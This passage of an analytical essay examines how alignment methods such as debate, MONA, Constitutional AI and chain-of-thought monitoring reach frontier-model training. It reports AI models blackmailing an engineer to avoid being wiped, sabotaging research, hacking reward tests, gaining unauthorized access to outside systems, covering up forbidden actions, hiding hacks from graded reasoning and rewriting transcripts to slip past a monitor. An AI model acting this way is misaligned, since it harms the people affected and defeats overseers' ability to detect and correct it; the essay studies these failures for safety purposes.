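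This is the best evidence in the Google DeepMind record for immaturity as an explanation. The people who had invested in the method tested it against a simple alternative, and the alternative did better. No post-training team had to reject the method. The experiment also pointed toward linear probes, which did ship. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and suggested using them for monitoring that takes little compute, and four of the eight authors later worked on the production version.

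### Debate is still unpublished

Debate has had a less definite outcome. By August 2024 the team had tested it with existing models, without training them to debate, and the results were discouraging. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate helped much less than theory suggested. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The debaters' arguments seemed good, so the team suspected that the models were bad at judging, and planned to train the judges before the debaters.

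In February 2025 Shah set a goal of showing by the end of the year that some form of debate "outperforms strong baselines in a realistic, challenging task". The researchers could make the human or AI feedback artificially weak, to imitate a situation where the model is smarter than its supervisors. Debate was one of six goals, and Shah guessed that the team would achieve four or five of them.

As of July 2026, the team had still not published its experimental work on debate. It may have missed its goal, or met it without writing up the results. The goal was only a demonstration, and didn't mention using debate to train Gemini.

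The team did publish some theory, including a new version of debate called prover-estimator debate. It addresses a long-standing problem, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones and hides a mistake in one of them. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. In the new version, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but can't, because the argument is too obscure for that debater as well. This makes progress on the problem, but it also shows that researchers were still revising the basic rules of debate.

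In a related experiment in amplified oversight, the team gave human raters AI help in checking facts. Showing raters evidence that the AI had found helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate. This work is closer to practical use, because a lab could apply the result to collect better labels without changing RL.

Another of the team's methods, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), would require a change to RL. It addresses cheating that takes several steps. For example, a model might write tests that are easy to pass and then write bad code that passes them. In ordinary RL, the reward for passing also reinforces the earlier decision to write easy tests. In MONA, an overseer scores the tests when the model writes them, based on how useful they are likely to be, and the later reward has no effect on that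 step. The model therefore gains nothing by setting up the cheat, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

The drawback is that the model also can't learn from a brilliant early step if the overseer doesn't see its value. Shah said in the December 2025 interview that labs might plausibly use MONA, but that it matters only when they run RL on long, multi-step tasks, which they had only really begun doing that year. He added that it would need much more human input and that he wasn't sure yet how big a problem this sort of cheating was. His explanation combines a lack of present need with the extra human work, and he gave it as someone whose own team had developed the method and whose manager co-led post-training.

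That reporting line also put Shah in an unusually good position to get a hearing for debate from the owners of the recipe, so access to them was probably not the main obstacle. The published record shows weak early results, a goal of beating the baselines, and more than a year of further experiments. Debate's immaturity explains this better than the division between teams does.

### Where Gemini gets its safety properties

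The interpretability researchers' most surprising finding about production training came from testing SFT separately from the later stages. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, they took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through RL and the rest of post-training.

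The comparison covered several kinds of behavior:

- How often the model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, and how often it seemed to realize that it was being tested.
- How often it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
- How often it cheated when asked to make a program run faster, with a timing script that it couldn't edit.
- How it responded to 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users of AI Studio, Google's service for developers.

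The SFT-only models and the released models behaved very similarly. The researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. They hadn't expected this and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

Readers raised some good objections. One suggested that Gemini's post-training team might be bad at safety RL and at noticing that it wasn't working. If so, the experiment shows a weakness in one lab's recipe rather than a general fact about RL. The same reader pointed out that the tests might miss the properties that RL does affect. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

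In SFT, a lab can train a model to imitate answers written by people or by another model. If an earlier Gemini that had gone through RL wrote some of the examples, RL could have shaped the new model's behavior indirectly, through the SFT data. The experiment would then show which stage passed the behavior on, but not where it originated.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers describe some of the SFT-only model's traits as "hereditary", including negative emotion and confusion about dates. So even if SFT is the right place to intervene, deleting the obviously bad examples may not be enough.

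Debate and MONA are mainly ways to improve the rewards used in RL. If RL currently has little effect on Gemini's safety properties, as the experiment suggests, modestly better rewards might not change them much either. But RL may have little effect because the existing safety rewards are poor, in which case better oversight could help a great deal. The experiment doesn't show which is true, but it gives the team a reason to try SFT first.

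A research team needs the pretrained model and the SFT data to tell which training stage produced a behavior. Someone outside Google can test the released Gemini but can't get either of these. An alignment team inside the company could be in the same position if the post-training team didn't share them. It might then spend years improving rewards for a stage that barely affects the behavior it cares about.

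However, a team can have access to Gemini's post-training without being in charge of it, as the interpretability team did when it ran the experiment. Readers had to ask whether the experiment used exactly the same data and settings as the production run, and only someone with access to the recipe could answer.

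## Anthropic's alignment researchers and the training of Claude

Some of Anthropic's alignment researchers go further than Google DeepMind's and make part of their lab's training data. If the ownership theory is right, Anthropic should be unusually good at getting safety methods into released models. It has put several into Claude, but most are inexpensive additions to existing stages of training, much like the methods OpenAI adopted. One Anthropic researcher has also warned that this kind of training often fails to carry over to new situations.

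### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's best-known alignment method reached its product quickly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, about three months before the public could use Claude. The aim, as Anthropic summarizes it on its Alignment Science blog, was to give a model explicit values from a written "constitution" instead of leaving it to pick them up from large numbers of human ratings. The method has two stages:

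1. Supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. It then criticizes its own answer using a principle from the constitution and writes a better one. Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
2. Reinforcement learning. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. The reward model learns from these choices and from human ratings of helpfulness.

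People therefore don't have to label harmful answers. Bai and colleagues presented the method as a way for AI to help supervise AI, so it is an early form of scalable oversight. In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it was using to train Claude this way, so the method had reached the fourth level of use, the training recipe. As with InstructGPT, there was no mature product recipe that the new method could disrupt.

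### Who trains Claude

On its team page, Anthropic describes its alignment researchers as developing "methods, environments, and datasets for training Claude" and trying to implement its ideal persona. In autumn 2026 Anthropic advertised a research residency whose possible mentors included the leaders of three alignment teams: Sara Price of Alignment Training, Ethan Perez of Alignment Science and Evan Hubinger of Alignment Stress-Testing. Alignment Science describes its subject as steering and controlling future AI systems, so it looks like an alignment research team. Judging by its name, Price's team is closer to a safety-training team.

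Anthropic may have used three names for the same team. It advertised jobs on an Alignment Finetuning team that trains models for moral reasoning, honesty and good character. It also advertised a similar job, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty*, on a "Finetuning Alignment" team. These may be one team, now called Alignment Training, but neither job ad confirms this.

Anthropic also has a production post-training group. Anthropic's April 2026 list of job openings, *Join our team*, has separate entries for Production Model Post-Training, Alignment Science, reward models and a product manager for "Model Behaviors". Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes another group, which studies how AI affects people and uses its findings to change Claude's behavior.

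Several groups can therefore influence how Claude behaves, but their job titles don't show who decides when they disagree. If a new alignment dataset made Claude more honest but slightly worse at coding, the final decision might rest with Price, with the head of post-training or with an executive. The ownership theory is about this kind of decision.

People seem to cross these boundaries. Adam Jermyn was an editor of *Circuits Updates* (2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, and a year later was the second author of a study on training Claude. He may have changed teams or just joined a project. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining to help design Claude's character and constitution.

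Jermyn's co-authors included Price; Hubinger; Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI after a dispute over compute for its Superalignment team; Amanda Askell, a philosopher known for her work on Claude's character; and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. So people who study alignment and people who design Claude's character work together on training Claude, whichever team is formally responsible for the training recipe.

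### The blackmail problem

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of how alignment research changed a commercial model. It concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. In one fictional test, a model with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped, and the emails also contain evidence that Kyle is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests.

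Claude 4, released in May 2025, was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Anthropic found agentic misalignment, along with greater susceptibility to jailbreaks and harmful system prompts. Although Anthropic found the misalignment before release, it didn't yet know the cause, and the fixes that Kutasov and colleagues describe went into later models.

The researchers considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, another part of training might have caused it, or safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests required the model to work with tools. When its safety training didn't cover a situation, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many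 of them from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

This also fits the "no present need" explanation. Chat training had been good enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once Claude started acting as an agent.

### What the researchers tried

In most of the experiments, researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their pretrained base models. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenarios, so neither could have learned about the test from its pretraining data.

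Training on situations that closely resembled the test, the obvious remedy, barely helped. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation, and trained on those. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse. The researchers think that this reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

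The researchers got better results by changing how Claude wrote the transcripts. They gave it extra instructions, for example to admit uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The resulting transcripts discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the chance to misbehave. OpenAI used a similar technique in deliberative alignment.

In the most efficient dataset, called "difficult advice", a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for help. This hardly resembles the test, since the AI isn't under threat and has no tools to misuse. To make the dataset, Claude wrote a problem based on one part of the constitution, improved it and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

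The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior on tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bad behavior filtered out | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, written with extra instructions | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
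| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The last row is the most striking, because the same kind of data with worse answers did almost nothing.

A more serious drawback of training on scenarios like the test was that it lowered the test score without reducing misalignment on a separate automated assessment, which uses simulated conversations to probe a model for many kinds of bad behavior. The training mostly made the test a less reliable measure of misalignment. The model trained on difficult advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behavior, though on an older version of the assessment.

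Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions about what an AI is like. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that resemble pretraining text. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, which is now a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Others were stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table partly because it covers only blackmail. These experiments also began with a pretrained model that had only a little chat training.

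About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding them reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers admit that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

The model learned the contents of its constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers suspect this is because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic published the same month, supports the same general approach. It found that models generalized better from alignment training when they had first been taught the content of their specification.

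Finally, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the RL environments that teach Claude to avoid harm. Claude's behavior on the tests then improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the task. *Teaching Claude Why* describes the reduction in agentic misalignment as substantial in its introduction, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant", so these additions were probably a minor part of the solution.

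To test whether the gains from documents survive RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and put all four through RL for harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but the RL was itself a kind of safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains would survive months of RL on coding tasks where cheating is rewarded.

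### What went into Claude

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic now aligns Claude using constitutional documents, high-quality supervised fine-tuning on difficult questions and a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. It has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and never misbehaved on the agentic misalignment tests.

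Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but the model misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The experiments showed the same pattern. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the new methods, because Anthropic also made more ordinary improvements to its data, environments and rewards.

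About six months passed between the releases of Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, compared with more than four years for RL from human feedback at OpenAI. The speed is decent evidence for the ownership theory. The blackmail was embarrassing, but it was less commercially urgent than GPT-3's inability to follow instructions, because it happened in invented scenarios and customers weren't losing money from it. The most useful test of the theory would be a method with little immediate product benefit whose inventors work close to the recipe, and this case comes closer to that than any of OpenAI's four methods.

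But the method was also easy to adopt. Three million tokens is a tiny dataset, and a lab can add it to SFT without changing how RL works. Anthropic might have been much slower to adopt a method that doubled the compute needed for every reward. Knowing how Claude was trained clearly helped Anthropic's researchers find the gap in its training, since outsiders couldn't have known that nearly all the safety data was chat.

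### Automating alignment research

If alignment methods are scarce, AI could help by inventing more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this through Anthropic's fellowship program in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). By November they had weakened the title's claim, dropping "Reliably" and limiting the failures to "well-characterized" ones. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had earlier co-written OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper.

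The researchers picked ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and a small open model that exhibited each one. For each problem, four AI agents surveyed the literature, then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

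For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its geometric mean would be zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by solving only part of the problem.

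The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from ideas by experienced safety researchers made no difference to how well they did.

The agents also beat the humans' own ideas, but Anthropic presents this comparison in a flattering way. On deception, it compares the 85% of the gap that Claude closed with the 20% that six human researchers closed on average. According to the same article, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

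The side effects would worry a post-training team more. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. These methods passed the check for lost capabilities because it could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Rohin Shah's main explanation for why safety changes don't get into Gemini was that they damage something else, and a ten-point drop in instruction-following would be a good reason to reject one.

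Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to real production. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten problems together in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This version had received some supervised training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

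Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But production training has to handle far more than ten known problems, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of test that produced the score. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive RL on other tasks. The study involved an unfinished Claude model, but neither the researchers nor Anthropic reports using the 2,400 examples to train a released one.

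Even so, the study weakens the idea that a shortage of researchers holds back fixes for known, measurable problems. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If Anthropic can generate hundreds of plausible fixes this cheaply, the scarce resources become room in the training recipe and the staff and compute needed to check the fixes for side effects.

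### Debate and other oversight methods

Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks can measure, and named scalable oversight as an example of the harder work they left out. Anthropic has studied scalable oversight for years. In 2022 it showed that people could do better at a task with help from a language model. Its Alignment Science blog has since covered methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without human labels, and AI agents that look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker supervisor.

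The three ingredients that Kutasov and colleagues list for aligning Claude don't include debate or any of these methods. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use them, because *Teaching Claude Why* is mostly about training data and environments and contains little about how Anthropic scores answers during RL, where debate would be most useful.

The oversight that Kutasov and colleagues do describe is closer to Constitutional AI, with Claude judging and rewriting answers according to a written document. This works as long as Claude can recognize a good answer, but it helps much less if the answer has a subtle flaw that Claude can't find.

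Anthropic could use better oversight methods. Kutasov and colleagues write that fully aligning a frontier model will require a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution, and that their own methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. These researchers help train Claude, so distance from production is a poor explanation for why Anthropic hasn't solved the problem. It is more plausible that better oversight methods are immature or too expensive, though the researchers don't identify a particular method that Anthropic tried and rejected.

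### Training that generalizes poorly

*Teaching Claude Why* seems to describe a success, but Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is much less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that most of the obvious approaches generalized badly, and recommended the few that did better. Their tests covered only a finite set of simulated situations, mostly on small and mid-sized models from 2025. Lindsey wrote seven months later, after more capable Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In four of the incidents Anthropic has investigated, Claude models gained unauthorized access to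 other organizations' systems, which a model can do even if it scores zero on blackmail tests.

Kutasov and colleagues had already seen a sign of the problem when a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5. Some of the training had apparently taught the model facts about a character called Claude without fully turning it into that character.

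Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub) that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, a team could keep fixing each new model's visible faults and still lack a method that works on a model too capable for people to check.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted toward work on current models, as Google DeepMind's alignment team did. They had mainly worked on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely, but over the past year they have given more attention to research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's explanation is that Anthropic needs to know why Claude misbehaved, detect misbehavior as it happens, and predict how training will change the model.

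The team is also working on monitors that read a model's internal activations, as Google DeepMind's probes do. Lindsey considers these monitors more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the easiest ways to catch misbehavior, although Anthropic has at times failed to keep that reasoning separate from the rewards used in training.

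## The recommendation not to train on a model's reasoning text

Most oversight methods require a post-training team to add something to the training recipe. Alignment researchers have also asked labs not to use any reward or penalty that depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Following this recommendation takes no extra compute or human labels. If expense is what keeps safety ideas out of released models, labs should have accepted this one easily. They mostly did, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each accidentally broken the rule while training several released models.

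### How grading the reasoning can make it less informative

In ordinary RL on a reasoning model, the grader scores only the answer, so the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look good. Suppose a lab trains a model to repair programs and gives it 1 point whenever the tests pass. Real repairs pass half the time, so they average 0.5 points, while a trick that fools the tests always gets 1. The model will probably learn the trick, but it gets no reward for hiding it. Its reasoning may therefore mention the trick, and staff who read that can fix the tests.

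The lab then subtracts 0.6 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 0.4, less than an honest repair, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. If training pushes the model toward cheating silently, the model will cheat just as much as before, and its reasoning will no longer warn the lab.

A 2025 study led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI found that this can happen. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that rewarding a model for well-behaved reasoning in its chain of thought (CoT) could lead it to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. Because of Baker's result, OpenAI adopted a policy against directly grading its models' reasoning during training.

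Google DeepMind later described one small training run, not part of any production model, in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The grader in this run could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so RL in general probably didn't cause the drop. The effect could be larger or smaller in production.

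Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives another reason for caution. Staff had the model rewrite transcripts of reward hacking to make them look less suspicious to a monitor. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the monitor's threshold for a severe issue. After up to 50 edits, with the monitor's comments available between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against its monitors. But a lab that did would give its model far more than 50 attempts.

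### A norm with exceptions

In July 2025 the recommendation spread well beyond OpenAI, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that labs should treat readable reasoning as a safety asset they could easily lose. Part of their argument is based on how the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, works. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it can carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom only by writing it as a token and reading it again. A long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which models usually write in language people can follow because they learned from human writing.

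Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to. This helps catch misbehavior, but it is less dependable than reasoning they have to write out, because training can change the tendency.

The paper had 41 authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief and chief scientist, signed it, as did Anca Dragan, who was a leader of Gemini post-training by that December. They signed as individuals and not for their companies, but some of them had authority over training. The request therefore didn't come only from alignment researchers trying to get the attention of a busy post-training team.

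Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of how monitorable a model is, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They didn't call for a ban on grading the reasoning, though people sometimes assume they did. They accepted that a lab might reasonably grade it if this greatly improved alignment and made monitoring only slightly worse. They warned that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

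Not training on the reasoning has a drawback too, even if it doesn't take more compute. A product team might want reasoning that is shorter, tidier or free of offensive content, and the obvious way to get it is to reward it. The team would have more reason to do so if users could read the raw reasoning, which is why the paper made no recommendation on whether to show it to them.

Shah and Farquhar credit their Google DeepMind team with helping to move the field from dismissing reasoning text as unfaithful to a "tentative industry consensus" that it is worth preserving. They are praising their own work, but the list of signatories supports the claim that researchers at several labs had come to agree. Their team considers some training on reasoning text acceptable, and it developed a framework for analyzing when a lab can optimize the reasoning without much risk to its legibility. It also developed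 a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a new architecture could do without writing anything down.

Some researchers now want to train on the reasoning deliberately, to make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra post-training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is roughly how much easier the output is to predict after reading the reasoning. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to fool one. It was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them because it had trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But the paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks informative while selectively concealing things. A lab that wants a simple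 rule for dozens of engineers still has a decent case for telling them not to grade the reasoning.

### How reasoning reached the rewards anyway

In the Mythos Preview risk update, Anthropic disclosed its largest known error. In about 8% of RL episodes, the code that calculates the reward had access to the model's reasoning. In some cases this code included a reward model. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of STEM problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic redacted part of this passage to protect intellectual property, and the public text doesn't explain who found the error, how they found it or what Anthropic did to prevent another.

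Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate technical error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to grading in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

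Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers some effect plausible. In one test, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same error affected the training of the earlier Opus 4.6.

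OpenAI's case came to light after Redwood Research praised the company for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning text. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect graded reasoning and used it to scan past training runs. The system found graded reasoning in GPT-5.4 Thinking, in the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and in two smaller models, but not in GPT-5.5. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (its attempts at tasks). OpenAI kept its policy and said it was improving its internal processes to prevent a repeat.

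OpenAI found no clear damage. The graders' access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the rewards they gave. The models' scores also stayed fairly constant on a monitorability measure from late 2025, when the company published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Staff also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant to check for damage.

Redwood Research, which saw a draft and got OpenAI to add missing information, wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining concern is about rare but important thoughts. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one affected trajectory in a thousand, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip), so OpenAI's tests could easily miss it.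 Over a very large RL run, this might still teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at about 3%.

Nobody seems to have broken the rule because they disagreed with it, except perhaps in the unclear case of Opus 4. Redwood Research suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that the rule was broken at Anthropic because many groups were building RL environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

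If that is right, the ownership theory needs some adjustment. Persuading the recipe's owners had mostly worked, but many groups contributed to the recipe. A single group can add a safety dataset, whereas a prohibition holds only if every group follows it. Putting alignment researchers under the head of post-training wouldn't fix that unless one of them also had the job of checking that every group complied.

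The check needn't take much work. Redwood suggested that someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If a share s of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰⁰.

| Case | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
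| Earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Reading samples would almost certainly have caught the biggest error if the reader knew what to look for, but it would be nearly useless for catching the smallest. For that, a lab needs an automated test, such as changing only the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up. That is very little effort for a frontier lab, so low priority is a better explanation for why the process was missing. Anthropic's safety case at the time didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

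### Decisions outside the rule

Even if labs followed the recommendation perfectly, the reasoning might not stay informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied how several stages of OpenAI's model development affect two rough indicators of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows, called controllability. Monitoring gets harder as either one increases.

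Better pretraining improves the first ability. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the n tokens that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect.

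A pretraining team works largely to lower perplexity, which it can do without using a reward, so the recommendation does not affect that team. If the recommendation were extended to pretraining, the lab would have to accept a weaker model or a less efficient design. Such tradeoffs hardly mattered for the original recommendation, but they would be a serious obstacle to adopting the extended one.

RL and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, meaning a model's ability to control its reasoning. OpenAI was more optimistic in March 2026, when it reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and that controllability fell quickly with more post-training. The November study suggests that labs can't count on RL to keep controllability low.

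Model-written data can also pass on old mistakes. Anthropic starts its models' training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from earlier ones in turn. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of their predecessors. A post-training team could follow the rule for a whole release, and the new model could still inherit reasoning habits from one trained without it. Redwood therefore thinks it would be a mistake for activists or lab staff to focus too much on accidental grading.

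The agreement did not require OpenAI to hold back Astra, a more capable model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Safety researchers said that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report the drop in monitorability in Astra's system card. This was what the paper had asked for, since the signatories had agreed only to measure monitorability and weigh it in their decisions. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a report that Astra uses a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can fit more reasoning between written tokens.

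Draganover wants every frontier lab to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' ability to work without visible reasoning changes as perplexity falls. Such measurements can reveal a loss of monitorability whatever its cause, including causes that a scan for graded reasoning would miss. But they can come too late to inform a release. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet.

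## Labs without a large separate alignment team: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and xAI

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some labs seem to employ few alignment researchers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that release their models' weights, have no publicly known alignment research team of comparable size. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, has had only a small safety staff. If separating alignment research from post-training keeps oversight methods out of training, these labs should adopt those methods more readily, or at least train their models in a visibly different way.

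The comparison is rough, partly because four labs are too few to establish a pattern. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also more open about their training recipes, so they would appear to use more methods even if every lab used the same ones. Neither publishes an organization chart, so either could have an alignment group that outsiders don't know about. The labs' aims differ too, since the Chinese labs' reports are mostly about building capable models efficiently, not supervising AI smarter than people.

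### DeepSeek-V3 judges its own answers

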